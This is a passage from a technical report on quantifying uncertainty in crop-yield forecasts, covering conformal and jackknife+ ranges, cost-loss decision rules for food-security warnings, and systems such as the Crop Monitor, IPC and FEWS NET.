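Their own method, the jackknife+, also uses the 20 partial models' forecasts for the coming season. Suppose the model fitted without 2012 missed that season by 20 bushels and forecasts 184 for the coming one. Subtracting and adding the miss gives a low value of 164 and a high value of 204. Every other season gives a pair in the same way. For a 90 percent range from 20 seasons, the low end is the second smallest of the low values and the high end is the 19th smallest of the high values. If leaving out a single season changes the forecast a lot, the pairs spread out and the range usually widens.

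A jackknife+ range with a nominal level of $1-\alpha$ is guaranteed only $1-2\alpha$ coverage, so a "90 percent" range is guaranteed to contain the actual yield at least 80 percent of the time. A forecaster who wants a guaranteed 90 percent has to set the nominal level at 95 percent, which takes at least 19 seasons of data. Barber and colleagues showed that no proof can remove the factor of two without further assumptions, although coverage in their experiments was generally close to the nominal level. The more cautious jackknife-minmax guarantees the full $1-\alpha$ but usually gives ranges that are too wide.

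CV+ saves computing time by leaving out groups of seasons instead of single ones. With 20 seasons in five groups, the guaranteed coverage of a 90 percent range drops to 67.5 percent. The time saved hardly seems worth the weaker guarantee for a regression that takes a second to fit, but it may be for a large neural network.

Random forests need less computation because the trees whose random samples missed a given record can predict it without any refitting. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) introduced this method, and Meehinkong and Ponnoprat (2025) provide free software for it in *coverforest*. But with county data, the samples would have to leave out whole seasons, because counties share the season's weather. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends the jackknife+ to grouped records by leaving out one group at a time, and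 a forecaster could treat each season as a group.

### Regions and bad seasons

The basic guarantee covers all forecasts together. Ranges that hold 90 percent of yields nationwide might hold 98 percent in irrigated districts and 75 percent in dry ones. Group-wise conformal prediction ranks each region's errors separately, which gives each region its own range width and guarantee. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023) applied the idea to photographs of crops and weeds. For yields, short records are again the difficulty, because each region needs nine held-out seasons for a 90 percent range. Forecasters can pool districts with similar farming, but they then lose the separate guarantees.

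Droughts pose the same problem and have fewer records. Over 30 seasons, ranges could contain 95 percent of yields in 27 ordinary seasons and only 45 percent in three droughts, and still average 90 percent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage under every set of conditions without making assumptions about the data. To guarantee coverage in drought years specifically, a forecaster has to collect records of enough droughts or rely on a model of them.

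### Records that drift

The rank argument assumes that errors are exchangeable, meaning that the coming season's error could just as well have occurred in any past season. Yield records don't fit this assumption well. For example, USDA's August forecasts have become more accurate, so the old errors would make a new range too wide. A warmer climate could make the range too narrow.

Even an unchanging trend line causes a small problem, because it predicts a season in the middle of the record more accurately than the next one. For the line through 30 US corn yields described earlier, the typical error is about 9.1 bushels per acre for a middle year and 9.6 for 2026.

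Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee when the conditions have changed but their effect on yield has not. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) summarizes the method, which weights each past error by the probability of its conditions now divided by their probability in the old record. If hot Julys have become twice as common, errors from those months count double. The proof assumes the ratio is known, but a forecaster can only estimate it.

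When forecasters can't describe the change that exactly, they can give recent errors more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) also describes this approach, and Barber and colleagues (2023) give a limit on how much coverage can fall in that case. *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) instead gives the most weight to errors from past situations that resemble the current one, which for crops might mean earlier dry springs.

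Giving older seasons less weight quickly reduces the effective amount of data. Suppose the coming season has a weight of 1 and each earlier season has 10 percent less weight than the one after it. Twenty past seasons then have a total weight of 7.9. The coming season makes up 1/8.9 of the total, or 11 percent, which is more than the 10 percent a 90 percent range can leave out, so there is no finite 90 percent range. A longer record would not help, since the past weights can never add up to the required 9. With a 5 percent reduction per season, 20 seasons have a total weight of about 12, which is enough for a 90 percent range but not for a 95 percent one.

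Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, works by changing the nominal level after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $\alpha_t$ is the share used in season $t$, $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10 percent and $\gamma$ at 0.05, a miss moves the next range from 90 to 94.5 percent, and nine seasons without a miss bring it back to 90. Two misses in a row move it to 99 percent, and a 99 percent range based on only 20 past errors is infinite. The method keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when the data drift, but for a forecast issued once a year the long run is several decades, so the method suits daily forecasts much better.

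### Three tests on crop yields

Three studies published in 2026 applied conformal ranges to yields. Taremwa, Ahishakiye and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-driven maize yield prediction across Uganda’s ZARDI zones*, used a regression on rainfall, temperature, sunlight and soil moisture to predict maize yields in Uganda's ten agricultural research zones. Mahmood, Hasan and Ahmad (2026), in *HSE-GNN-CP*, predicted six crops in 15 countries. They combined forests and boosted trees with a graph network, which links countries whose rainfall tends to vary together. Qureshi, Wajid and Samad (2026), in *Cross-Scale Mixture-of-Experts with Conformal Uncertainty for Reliable Crop Yield Prediction*, trained a neural network on a larger set of national yields. All three reported coverage close to the nominal level:

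| Study | Records | How the study split them | Nominal level | Coverage | Average width, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taremwa and colleagues | 80 | each of four years withheld in turn | 90% | 91.7% | 1.68 |
| | | | 95% | 96.3% | 2.12 |
| Mahmood and colleagues | 3,060 | at random: 60% to fit, 20% to rank errors, 20% to test | 80% | 80.7% | 1.12 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | 28,242 | at random: 60% to fit, 10% to tune, 10% to rank errors, 20% to test | 90% | 90.1% | 8.88 |

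The Ugandan study has the most realistic split, but its coverage figures are weak evidence of coverage in future seasons. Taremwa and colleagues appear to have used the same errors to set the width of the ranges and to measure their coverage. A range that reaches the 95th percentile of a set of errors will contain about 95 percent of those errors, however accurate the model is. The 95 percent ranges are also wide, spanning 2.12 tonnes when the average yield was 1.79. The climate data barely improved the forecasts, which had an RMSE of 0.985 tonnes, compared with 0.993 for predicting the average.

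They also calculated a 95 percent range for each zone. These ranges were 0.84 to 4.62 tonnes wide and contained all the yields in two zones, 83.3 percent in five and only 66.7 percent in three. Each zone had eight recorded yields (two seasons a year for four years), too few for a conformal range at 90 or 95 percent. Some seasons may also be missing from the calculation, because 83.3 and 66.7 percent match five and four yields out of six. The widths are a fair guide to where forecasts are worst, but it is best to ignore the 95 percent label.

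The graph-network study is stronger evidence for the correction itself. Mahmood and colleagues first took a range from the spread of 30 versions of their model, each trained on a different random sample of the data. These "80 percent" ranges contained only 40 percent of the test yields. Conformalized quantile regression moved each end outward by 0.32 tonnes per hectare, which more than doubled the average width and raised coverage to 80.7 percent. With 50 versions, the uncorrected coverage was still below half, probably because the spread left out the variation in individual seasons' yields.

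The random split mixes years, so the test is easier than forecasting a new season. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates the model's accuracy, and they chose the random split partly to keep enough records for ranking errors. The errors used to correct the ranges came from the same test, so the corrected ranges are likely to be too narrow for a new season.

Qureshi and colleagues also split their records at random, and their result shows that coverage means little when the ranges are too wide to be useful. Their ranges extend 4.44 tonnes per hectare either side of the forecast for every crop and country, so a wheat forecast of 3 tonnes per hectare would have a range of −1.4 to 7.4. The network was trained to predict the logarithm of yield, but they ranked its errors in tonnes, so high-yielding crops with large errors probably determined the width for all the others.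 Ranking the errors on the logarithmic scale would have made the width proportional to the forecast.

Separate rankings for each crop would also have helped. They tried this only on a million artificial plot records, where coverage was between 89.6 and 90.5 percent for every crop, so there was little to correct.

A test closer to real forecasting would keep the seasons in order. With the 34 years of data that Mahmood and colleagues had, a forecaster could fit the model to 1990–2006, rank one error per year for 2007–2015, and test the ranges on 2016–2023. That would give nine errors for each crop and country, the minimum for a 90 percent range, so the largest of them would set the range's width.

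## The case for chances and categories in food-security warnings

If a forecast gives a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.4 tonnes per hectare for a district's maize yield, an aid agency still has to decide whether to ship food now or wait for the harvest. People who favor chances and categories want the forecaster to also state the chance of a harvest bad enough to require aid, or a plain class such as "poor" or "failure".

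### From a forecast to the chance of a bad harvest

An exceedance probability is the chance that yield ends above, or below, a threshold that matters to a decision. Food-security agencies mostly want the chance of ending below it. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, that chance is

$$P(Y<c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the final yield, $c$ the threshold, $\mu$ the forecast and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the forecast error. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

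Suppose the forecast is 1.9 tonnes per hectare, and families in the district run short of food if the yield falls below 1.6. If the forecast's standard deviation is 0.3, the chance of a shortage is 16 percent. If it is 0.5, the chance is 27 percent. The 90 percent ranges are 1.4 to 2.4 and 1.1 to 2.7. Both include 1.6, so someone who only checks whether the threshold is inside the range would treat the two forecasts alike.

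More uncertainty raises the chance of a crisis only when the forecast is above the threshold. If the forecast were 1.4, which is below the threshold, the chance would fall from 75 percent to 66 percent as the standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a yield below 1.6 without assuming a bell curve. With 20 past errors, the forecaster adds each one to the new forecast and counts how many of the results fall below 1.6. Each result counts for 5 percentage points, so the estimate can change only in steps of that size. A crop simulation run with the weather of 20 past years allows the same count, once the forecaster has added the model's own error.

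### How high the chance has to be

Let $C$ be the cost of acting early and $L$ the loss that early action would avoid if the harvest turned out badly. Acting costs $C$ whatever happens. Waiting costs $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. The agency should therefore act when

$$pL>C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Say that sending food early costs $5 million and would avoid $20 million of later emergency aid, illness and lost livestock. The cost-loss ratio is 25 percent, and the two forecasts lead to different decisions:

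| Forecast | Standard deviation | Chance below 1.6 | Average loss from waiting | Cost of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.3 | 16% | $3.2 million | $5 million | wait |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 27% | $5.5 million | $5 million | act |

The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 0.44. An estimate from 20 past errors is typically off by about 16 percent, which is too imprecise to separate values close to that threshold. But mistakes near the threshold cost little. When the chance is 27 percent, acting saves only about half a million dollars on average compared with waiting. Ranges that are far too narrow do much more harm. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 and the forecaster states 0.2, the chance appears to be 7 percent and the agency waits when it should act.

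The rule also assumes that the agency cares only about average costs, but many users worry more about the worst case. Li, Giuliani and Castelletti (2017), in *A coupled human–natural system to assess the operational value*, simulated farmers near Milan who used seasonal forecasts to choose their crops from 2001 to 2005. Some planned for the best outcome and others for the worst. The ranking of the forecasts by usefulness changed with the farmers' attitude to risk, and a more accurate yield forecast did not always lead to better choices. Five seasons of simulated decisions are weak evidence about real ministries. A ministry that fears hunger much more than wasted aid can still use the rule if it assigns a larger loss to hunger, which lowers the chance at which it acts.

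A single probability is enough for a yes-or-no decision, but not for deciding how much grain to import. Suppose a country has a million hectares of maize and needs 2.0 million tonnes, and importing a tonne costs a quarter of the harm done by lacking it. Under the rule, applied tonne by tonne, the ministry should keep importing until the chance of needing the next tonne drops to 25 percent. It should import about 300,000 tonnes if the forecast's standard deviation is 0.3, and about 440,000 if it is 0.5. This calculation needs the whole forecast distribution, as does a farmer's choice of how much grain to sell before harvest.

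### How the Crop Monitor states the prospects

The main warning systems mostly use categories and words. GEOGLAM's *Crop Monitor* began under a 2011 G20 plan on food prices, and more than 40 partner organizations agree on its ratings each month. Its early-warning edition covers countries at risk of food shortages. Crop Monitor defines the classes against the average of the past five years:

| Class | Meaning | When analysts may use it |
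|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | much better than average | from grain filling to harvest |
| Favourable | slightly below to slightly above average | any stage |
| Watch | close to average, but with a risk to final yields | up to the reproductive stage |
| Poor | yields likely to be 10 to 25 percent below average | when recovery is unlikely |
| Failure | yields likely to be 25 percent or more below average | any stage |

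Watch is the only class that mainly describes uncertainty, because a crop rated Watch can still recover. The rating could cover a 15 percent chance of a poor harvest or a 50 percent chance. Analysts adjust for places where the average is misleading. Where conflict is affecting crops, they normally compare the crops with the average from before the fighting, because an average over five years of war would make a bad harvest look normal.

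FAO uses a looser category, a "high likelihood" of cereal production below the five-year average. Its *Countries with unfavourable crop production prospects* (November 2026) listed 19 countries in that category, 18 of them mainly because of bad weather. A shortfall of 2 percent and one of 40 percent would both qualify, so a country's place on the list is little more than a reason to look closer.

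### Where the harvest enters a hunger warning

Hunger depends on whether people can get food, and a yield forecast covers only part of that. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international scale for hunger, has five phases, which are minimal (1), stressed (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) and famine (5). An area is in crisis when at least 20 percent of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. In each country, analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meet two to four times a year to agree on a phase. They compare household surveys with information on prices, conflict and markets.

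The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, uses the same scale but does its own analysis. According to FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections*, its analysts look eight months ahead and publish a full outlook every February, June and October. They work in eight steps:

1. Set the area and period.
2. Classify current hunger.
3. Make assumptions about the coming months.
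4. Work out the effects on poor households' income.
5. Work out the effects on their sources of food.
6. Classify the households.
7. Classify the area.
8. List events that could change the result.

Analysts use yield forecasts in the third step. In FEWS NET's *Peak lean season emerges as El Niño stalls kiremt rains* (2026), the June outlook for Ethiopia, they expected the main harvest, which normally supplies over 85 percent of the country's cereals, to be below average. They combined this with assumptions about food, fuel and fertilizer prices, farm work, fighting in Amhara and Tigray, and a safety-net program that would reach only some of its usual recipients. Based on these, they expected much of the northeast to improve from Crisis to Stressed in October, when households would have about three months of their own grain.

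Prices and conflict also change how bad a harvest has to be before people go hungry. Maize and sorghum in the northern town of Sekota already cost more than twice their five-year average in May, so families there could buy less food to make up for a poor harvest. If high prices raised the crisis threshold in the earlier example from 1.6 to 1.75 tonnes per hectare, the chance of a crisis with a standard deviation of 0.3 would rise from 16 to 31 percent. The agency would then act, even though the yield forecast had not changed. This is the best reason for an aid agency to want a hunger category as well as a yield range.

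Food-security warnings tend to give numerical chances for the weather but not for its effects on crops and hunger. In August 2026, FSNWG (2026), an East African working group on food security, gave a 95 percent chance that El Niño would be strong or very strong by late that year, but described the likely effect on crops in words. FEWS NET likewise called the Ethiopian harvest "likely" to be below average without saying how likely or by how much.

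These systems were all running in late 2026, with some gaps. GEOGLAM (2026) issued its early-warning Crop Monitor in September, and the IPC published new alerts in October. FEWS NET went offline for six months in early 2025 when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). In the summer of 2026, FEWS NET paused reporting on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, and the State Department said reports would resume in September. A ministry that ties its decisions to another organization's categories needs a plan for months when that organization doesn't publish them.

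### Seasonal forecasts for Ghana, Kenya and Zimbabwe

In *From seasonal climate forecasts to a crop yield early warning system*, Saldivia Gonzatti, Paparrizos and Biemans (2026) of Wageningen University tested whether forecast chances of a poor harvest are useful even before sowing. They fed a set of seasonal weather forecasts into the LPJmL crop simulation to get a distribution of yields for Ghana, Kenya and Zimbabwe. They then ran the system for 30 past seasons and compared its forecasts with ones based only on how often each outcome had occurred before.

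Over the full range of yields, the forecasts were often little better than that simple comparison, but for several combinations of crop and region they could still distinguish bad seasons from others. Both can be true if, for example, a model gives a 30 percent chance of a poor harvest before most bad seasons and 20 percent before most good ones. Even if those probabilities were wrong and the model's ranges hardly narrower than usual, the higher probability would still be a warning. This supports using categories where the data can't justify a narrow range.

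Under the cost-loss rule, the ministry compares the chance of a bad harvest with the cost-loss ratio, so the chances must be accurate as well as correctly ranked. The ministry can use the 30 past seasons to make a rough correction. Suppose the ten seasons with the highest forecast risk included four bad harvests and the other 20 included two. The ministry could then treat a high-risk forecast as a 40 percent chance and any other as 10 percent. With only ten seasons in the high-risk group, the 40 percent has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true chance might not exceed a cost-loss ratio of 25 percent, even though the estimate is well above it.

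There are two further reasons for caution. First, the public version of the system, Wageningen University & Research's *Foodshed Information Service*, covers ten crops or crop groups, including maize, rice and groundnuts, at national and district levels. With so many combinations of crop and place, some forecasts will appear to predict bad harvests by luck. Second, the team's paper *Integrating Seasonal Forecasts with Process-Based Crop Modeling for Responsive Adaptation* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Biemans and Paparrizos, 2025) describes checking results against weather data. If the 30-year test compared forecasts with yields simulated from the actual weather, its scores leave out the crop model's own errors, much as the Nebraska ranges do.

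The online service is still a beta version. It updates its forecasts monthly and issues them up to two months before sowing, early enough for farmers to change what they plant. The team also intended them for decisions about food reserves, cash transfers and food aid. For those decisions, a ministry could wait for a forecast made during the season, which should be more accurate, as long as it still left time to buy and move the grain.

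### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Some agencies decide before the season begins how they will respond to a forecast. They agree on the forecast level that will trigger action, what the action will be and how it will be funded, so nobody has to argue for funds while the crop is failing. They can choose the trigger level by testing several on past seasons.

Here is an invented record of 30 seasons, six of which had bad harvests. As before, early action costs $5 million and prevents $20 million in losses if the harvest is bad.

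| Act when the chance exceeds | Times acted | Bad harvests caught | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | $80 million |
| 25% | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | $65 million |
| 10% | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 | $90 million |
| never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | $120 million |

The 25 percent trigger has the lowest cost, as expected from the rule, even though nearly half of its warnings are false alarms. It saves $55 million compared with never acting. With a perfect forecast, the cost would have been $30 million and the saving $90 million.

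Donors may find the false alarms hard to accept. An agency that acts on a 27 percent chance should expect no crisis nearly three times out of four, and it should tell its donors this beforehand. Li, Giuliani and Castelletti warn that issuing more early warnings often produces more false alarms, which can discourage people from using the forecasts at all. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if food sent early prevents the famine.

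FEWS NET largely missed signs of famine in South Sudan in 2020, according to *The U.S. shut down its famine warning system* (Spitzer, 2025). In 2024, FEWS NET issued a famine alert for Gaza and withdrew it after a US ambassador criticized it. The withdrawal doesn't show that the alert was wrong.

There is also evidence that the warnings influence decisions. A former adviser at the US aid agency USAID told NPR that FEWS NET data helped planners choose the towns and counties for food drops in Sudan's Nuba Mountains in 2024. The planners needed to know where people were hungriest, which they could not have learned from a yield range.

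A warning may change little if no money is set aside to act on it. As the outlook for Ethiopia worsened in the autumn of 2026, about 700,000 people received food aid in September, 73 percent fewer than in August, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026). Some distribution data were missing, so the true drop may have been smaller. Aid agencies that favor pre-agreed triggers can cite cases like this, because a trigger with its own fund doesn't depend on donors' willingness to give in a bad year.

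### Cases close to the line

Critics object that categories hide how close an area is to the boundary. An area with 19 percent of its people in Phase 3 or worse is classed as Stressed, while a nearly identical area with 20 percent is classed as in Crisis, which is supposed to bring urgent help.

The line also seems to affect the assessments. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* examined nearly 10,000 local IPC assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. The researchers grouped them by the share of people in Phase 3 or worse and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many assessments each group would contain if the 20 percent line made no difference. Compared with the curve, there were too many assessments just below the line and too few at or just above it. This suggests that analysts who are unsure tend to choose the lower phase. Many donors suspect the opposite,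 and several of the more than 20 officials and analysts the researchers interviewed thought the IPC inflated its numbers to attract funds.

The researchers also estimated that the IPC misses about one in five acutely hungry people. That figure is less certain than the clustering below the threshold, because it depends on treating the average of several survey measures as the truth, and those measures often disagree.

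Labels also depend on who assigns them. When Uganda switched from FEWS NET's classification to the IPC's, the change of method alone added 3.3 million people to the Phase 3 count, according to World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026).

One reply is to publish the figures behind each category, as the IPC already does by estimating how many people are in each phase. A donor can then tell an area with 19 percent of its people in Phase 3 or worse from one with 5 percent. Replacing the categories with chances would help less than it seems, because an agency that acts at a 25 percent chance still has a threshold, and a committee that sets the chance by judgment can choose 24 percent to stay below it. Calculating the chance with a formula fixed before the season leaves less room for such adjustments.

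### Different users, different thresholds

Most weather services give all users seasonal rainfall forecasts in the same three categories, as the chances of rainfall in the lowest, middle and highest third of past seasons. Hansen, Dinku and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible forecast presentation overcomes longstanding obstacles to using probabilistic seasonal forecasts* that these thirds match few real decisions. Malaria planners in southern Africa want the chance of rainfall in the lowest or highest quarter, disaster managers care about the wettest tenth, and a farmer's threshold depends on the crop. The public often hears only that rain will be "normal to above-normal", without the chances.

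Hansen and colleagues developed an online map that lets users set the threshold themselves. For each place, the system corrects the seasonal forecast using local records and builds a full distribution from its past errors. The user can then read off the chance of rainfall above or below any amount. The same format works for yields, and researchers have already built a prototype for coffee in Guatemala. For the forecast of 1.9 tonnes per hectare, the chances of ending below four thresholds are:

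| Threshold, tonnes per hectare | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 37% | 42% |
| 1.6 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.4 | 5% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 1% | 8% |

An agency with a cost-loss ratio of 10 percent and a yield threshold of 1.6 would act on either forecast. One that helps only when yields fall below 1.4 would act on only the second. The forecaster doesn't need to know either agency's costs.

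The table also shows that the uncertainty estimate matters most at the lowest thresholds. The two columns differ by a few percentage points at 1.8, but at 1.2 one chance is eight times the other. The lower thresholds also have the fewest past seasons to check them against. With 20 or 30 years of errors, a forecaster can estimate the chance at 1.6 usefully, but the estimate at 1.2 depends mostly on the shape of the bell curve.

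### When the most likely outcome is not the dangerous one

A single category normally describes the most likely outcome, and this can be the same for two very different risks. Suppose the district's five-year average is 2.0 tonnes per hectare, so that under the Crop Monitor's definitions a Poor harvest starts at 1.8 and a Failure at 1.5. With the forecast of 1.9, the chances are:

| Outcome | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
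|---|---|---|
| Better than Poor | 63% | 58% |
| Poor | 28% | 21% |
| Failure | 9% | 21% |

An analyst who had to choose one class would choose the same one in both columns, although a Failure is more than twice as likely in the second. Publishing the chance of each class would show this difference while keeping the classes.

A scenario built from many assumptions has a similar problem. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, all five will hold only about a third of the time. Assumptions about hunger are not independent, since poor rain cuts both the harvest and farm work and raises prices, so the chance that all five hold would be higher. Even so, the "most likely" scenario may well have less than a 50 percent chance of happening.

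FEWS NET deals with this in its eighth step, and Ethiopia in 2026 shows the value and limits of doing so. The June outlook listed a "significantly below-average" harvest as a credible alternative that could keep northern, central and eastern farming areas in Crisis or worse. By the October outlook, as allAfrica reported, this had become the main scenario. FEWS NET estimated yield losses above 40 percent in the lowlands of East and West Hararghe and 10 to 20 percent at higher elevations. It expected Emergency conditions in the worst-hit areas from February 2027. Heavier fighting in Tigray, another alternative in the June outlook, had also occurred. A careful reader of the June outlook had four months' notice of both dangers but could not tell whether the chance of the bad harvest was 15 percent or 45 percent. That difference would determine whether an agency with a cost-loss ratio of 25 percent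 should act.

Both systems issue a separate warning for famine. IPC (2025) describes a "risk of Famine" as a worst case that has a realistic chance of happening but is not the most likely outcome. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) sorts the likelihood of a famine scenario into five levels, from very low to very high. FEWS NET issues a statement when the level reaches "moderate". At "high" or "very high", famine becomes the main projection.

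These warnings seem to pick out places in danger. In May 2026 the IPC named parts of Sudan as at risk of Famine. By October, hospital and clinic admissions for severe malnutrition had risen sharply in several of those areas, according to Food Security Portal (2026). A proper test would also compare areas that had a warning with areas that did not.

FEWS NET attaches no numbers to the five levels, so nobody can check their calibration, and two donors may read "moderate" as different chances. If FEWS NET defined "moderate" as, say, 20 to 40 percent, about four to eight of every 20 such warnings should be followed by famine, or fewer if aid prevents some.

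The cost-loss rule also suggests that FEWS NET's threshold for warnings may be too high. Famine does so much harm that early action could be worthwhile at a chance of 5 or 10 percent, which FEWS NET might call "low" and would then not announce. It has a sensible reason to wait, since severe drought is always possible in the Horn of Africa and a permanent warning would soon lose its effect. But FEWS NET could publish the "low" cases as numbers in its regular outlooks and keep the formal statement for "moderate" ones, so that an agency with cheap precautions available could start earlier.

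## Whether a 90 percent range holds 90 percent of the time on a short record

Every method so far gives a range with a stated probability, and readers can check that probability only by counting how often past yields fell inside the range. Most yield records cover 15 to 45 seasons, which is enough to show that a range is badly wrong but not enough to tell a good range from a mediocre one.

### Eighteen out of twenty

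Suppose that 18 of 20 final yields fell inside a forecaster's 90 percent ranges. The empirical coverage is 90 percent, but the true coverage (the share that would fall inside over a very long run of similar seasons) could be quite different. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval for such counts because the usual approximation works badly for shares near 100 percent. The interval's lower end is the true coverage at which 18 or more yields would have only a 2.5 percent chance of falling inside, and its upper end is the true coverage at which 18 or fewer would. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 68 to 99 percent.

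| Seasons tested | Inside the range | 95 percent interval for true coverage | Chance that a method with 80 percent coverage does at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% | 21% |
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% | 12% |
| 40 | 36 | 76% to 97% | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | under 1% |

A test needs about 70 seasons to have an 80 percent chance of catching a method whose 90 percent range really contains the actual yield only 80 percent of the time, while keeping the risk of rejecting a sound method to 5 percent. With 20 seasons, an agency that rejected every method whose range contained the actual yield in 16 or fewer would reject about 13 percent of perfectly calibrated methods.

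Short tests can reveal large failures. In the Australian wheat test by Li, Kitsios and colleagues, the 95 percent ranges with a shared error variance contained 15 of 21 yields. If the seasons were independent, calibrated ranges would contain 15 or fewer only about once in 2,000 such tests. The ranges with separate variances contained 19 of 21, which fits a true coverage anywhere from 70 to 99 percent. The test is therefore strong evidence against the shared-variance ranges, but only weak evidence that the separate-variance ranges achieve 95 percent coverage.

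### The range in hand

Conformal prediction also has this problem, even though its coverage is proven. The proof covers only the average over many possible records, and a ministry has just one. If the 20 held-out seasons in that record happened to be calm, the ministry's range will be too narrow.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues work out how much coverage varies from one record to another. Give each past error a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of all possible errors that are smaller. These scores behave like random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true coverage $C$ of the range is the score of the error that set its width, here the 19th smallest of 20, so it behaves like the 19th smallest of 20 random numbers. Statisticians call this a Beta(19, 2) distribution, and the chance that coverage is below some value $c$ is

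$$P(C<c)=20c^{19}-19c^{20}$$

A nominal 90 percent range from 20 seasons has about a 7 percent chance of covering less than 80 percent of outcomes ($c=0.8$) and about a 39 percent chance of covering less than 90 percent ($c=0.9$). Even with 100 past errors, about one range in ten covers less than 86 percent.

Their 2025 proposal is to guarantee something about the single range instead of the average. The forecaster chooses a minimum acceptable coverage $C_{min}$ and a confidence level $1-\alpha$, then uses the smallest past error for which

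$$P(C\ge C_{min})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The stronger guarantee can require a wider range. In the earlier list of 20 held-out errors, the 19th smallest was 10.1 bushels and the largest was 16.5. A forecaster who wants 95 percent confidence of covering at least 80 percent of yields has to use the largest error, which makes the range 63 percent wider than using the 19th. For 90 percent confidence, the 19th is enough, so the range doesn't need to be widened. Even the largest of 20 errors gives only 88 percent confidence of covering at least 90 percent of yields. Raising that to 95 percent confidence takes 29 held-out seasons.

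Here is the lowest coverage that a forecaster can promise with 95 percent confidence:

| Held-out seasons | Ordinary 90 percent conformal range | Range that reaches the largest past error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 74% |
| 15 | 82% | 82% |
| 20 | 78% | 86% |
| 30 | 80% | 90% |
| 45 | 84% | 94% |

The ordinary range does better with 15 seasons than with 20 only because rounding up forces it to use the largest of the 15. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues designed the method for fast substitutes for engineering simulations, whose owners can pay for more data, whereas a ministry can't add seasons to its record.

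### Nine hundred counties in one summer

Forecasters who use machine learning have thousands of outcomes to test, such as 9,000 from ten seasons in 900 counties, but shared weather makes the misses cluster. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two counties' results (inside or outside the range) in the same season. Then $K$ seasons with $J$ counties each are worth about

$$n_{eff}=\frac{JK}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

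independent outcomes. When $J$ is large this is close to $K/\rho$, and adding more counties hardly changes it.

In the earlier example, each county's error had a local part with a standard deviation of 12 bushels and a part shared by all counties with a standard deviation of 8. If both parts follow bell curves, $\rho$ is about 0.06 for a 90 percent range, and the 9,000 outcomes carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. If the two standard deviations are swapped, so that most of the error is shared, $\rho$ is about 0.31 and the 9,000 outcomes carry as much information as 32 independent ones.

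Counties help with questions about county ranges, but they add very little for a national range, because the local errors mostly cancel and only ten shared errors are left. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) reports similar results from simulations. When the task was to predict an observation from a new group, which for a yield forecaster is the coming season, coverage was about the same with 20, 100 or 1,000 observations per group.

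*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* offers a stronger guarantee, which limits how much misses can be concentrated in particular conditions. It makes the ranges slightly wider if the model is accurate and wider still if it isn't. But the guarantee requires independent repeated measurements, and yields from 900 counties under the same heat dome are not independent.

### What a random split can hide

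In an extreme case, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, predicted wheat and maize yields from a public table of 414 rows. Their boosted decision trees (XGBoost) had an R-squared of 0.994 when tested on randomly withheld rows, but −0.20, worse than always predicting the average, when tested on whole withheld years. They then found that the table held only 46 real observations. Someone had merged it with a temperature file containing nine readings per year, so each yield appeared nine times, and nearly every yield in the random test was also in the training data.

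The typical error rose from 0.06 tonnes per hectare in the random test to 0.82 when whole years were withheld. If errors followed a bell curve, a 90 percent range based on the random test would have contained only about 10 percent of the yields in the withheld years.

With the copies removed, the R-squared was 0.54 for the random test and 0.24 for withheld years. Copying caused most of the inflation, but some remained. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026), on Sierra Leone, describes leaks that are harder to spot. If a model's inputs include last year's yield or a rolling average, a random split lets information about the test year into the training data through neighboring years. An input can also be nearly the same as the yield, such as a "cereals" total in a country that grows mostly rice.

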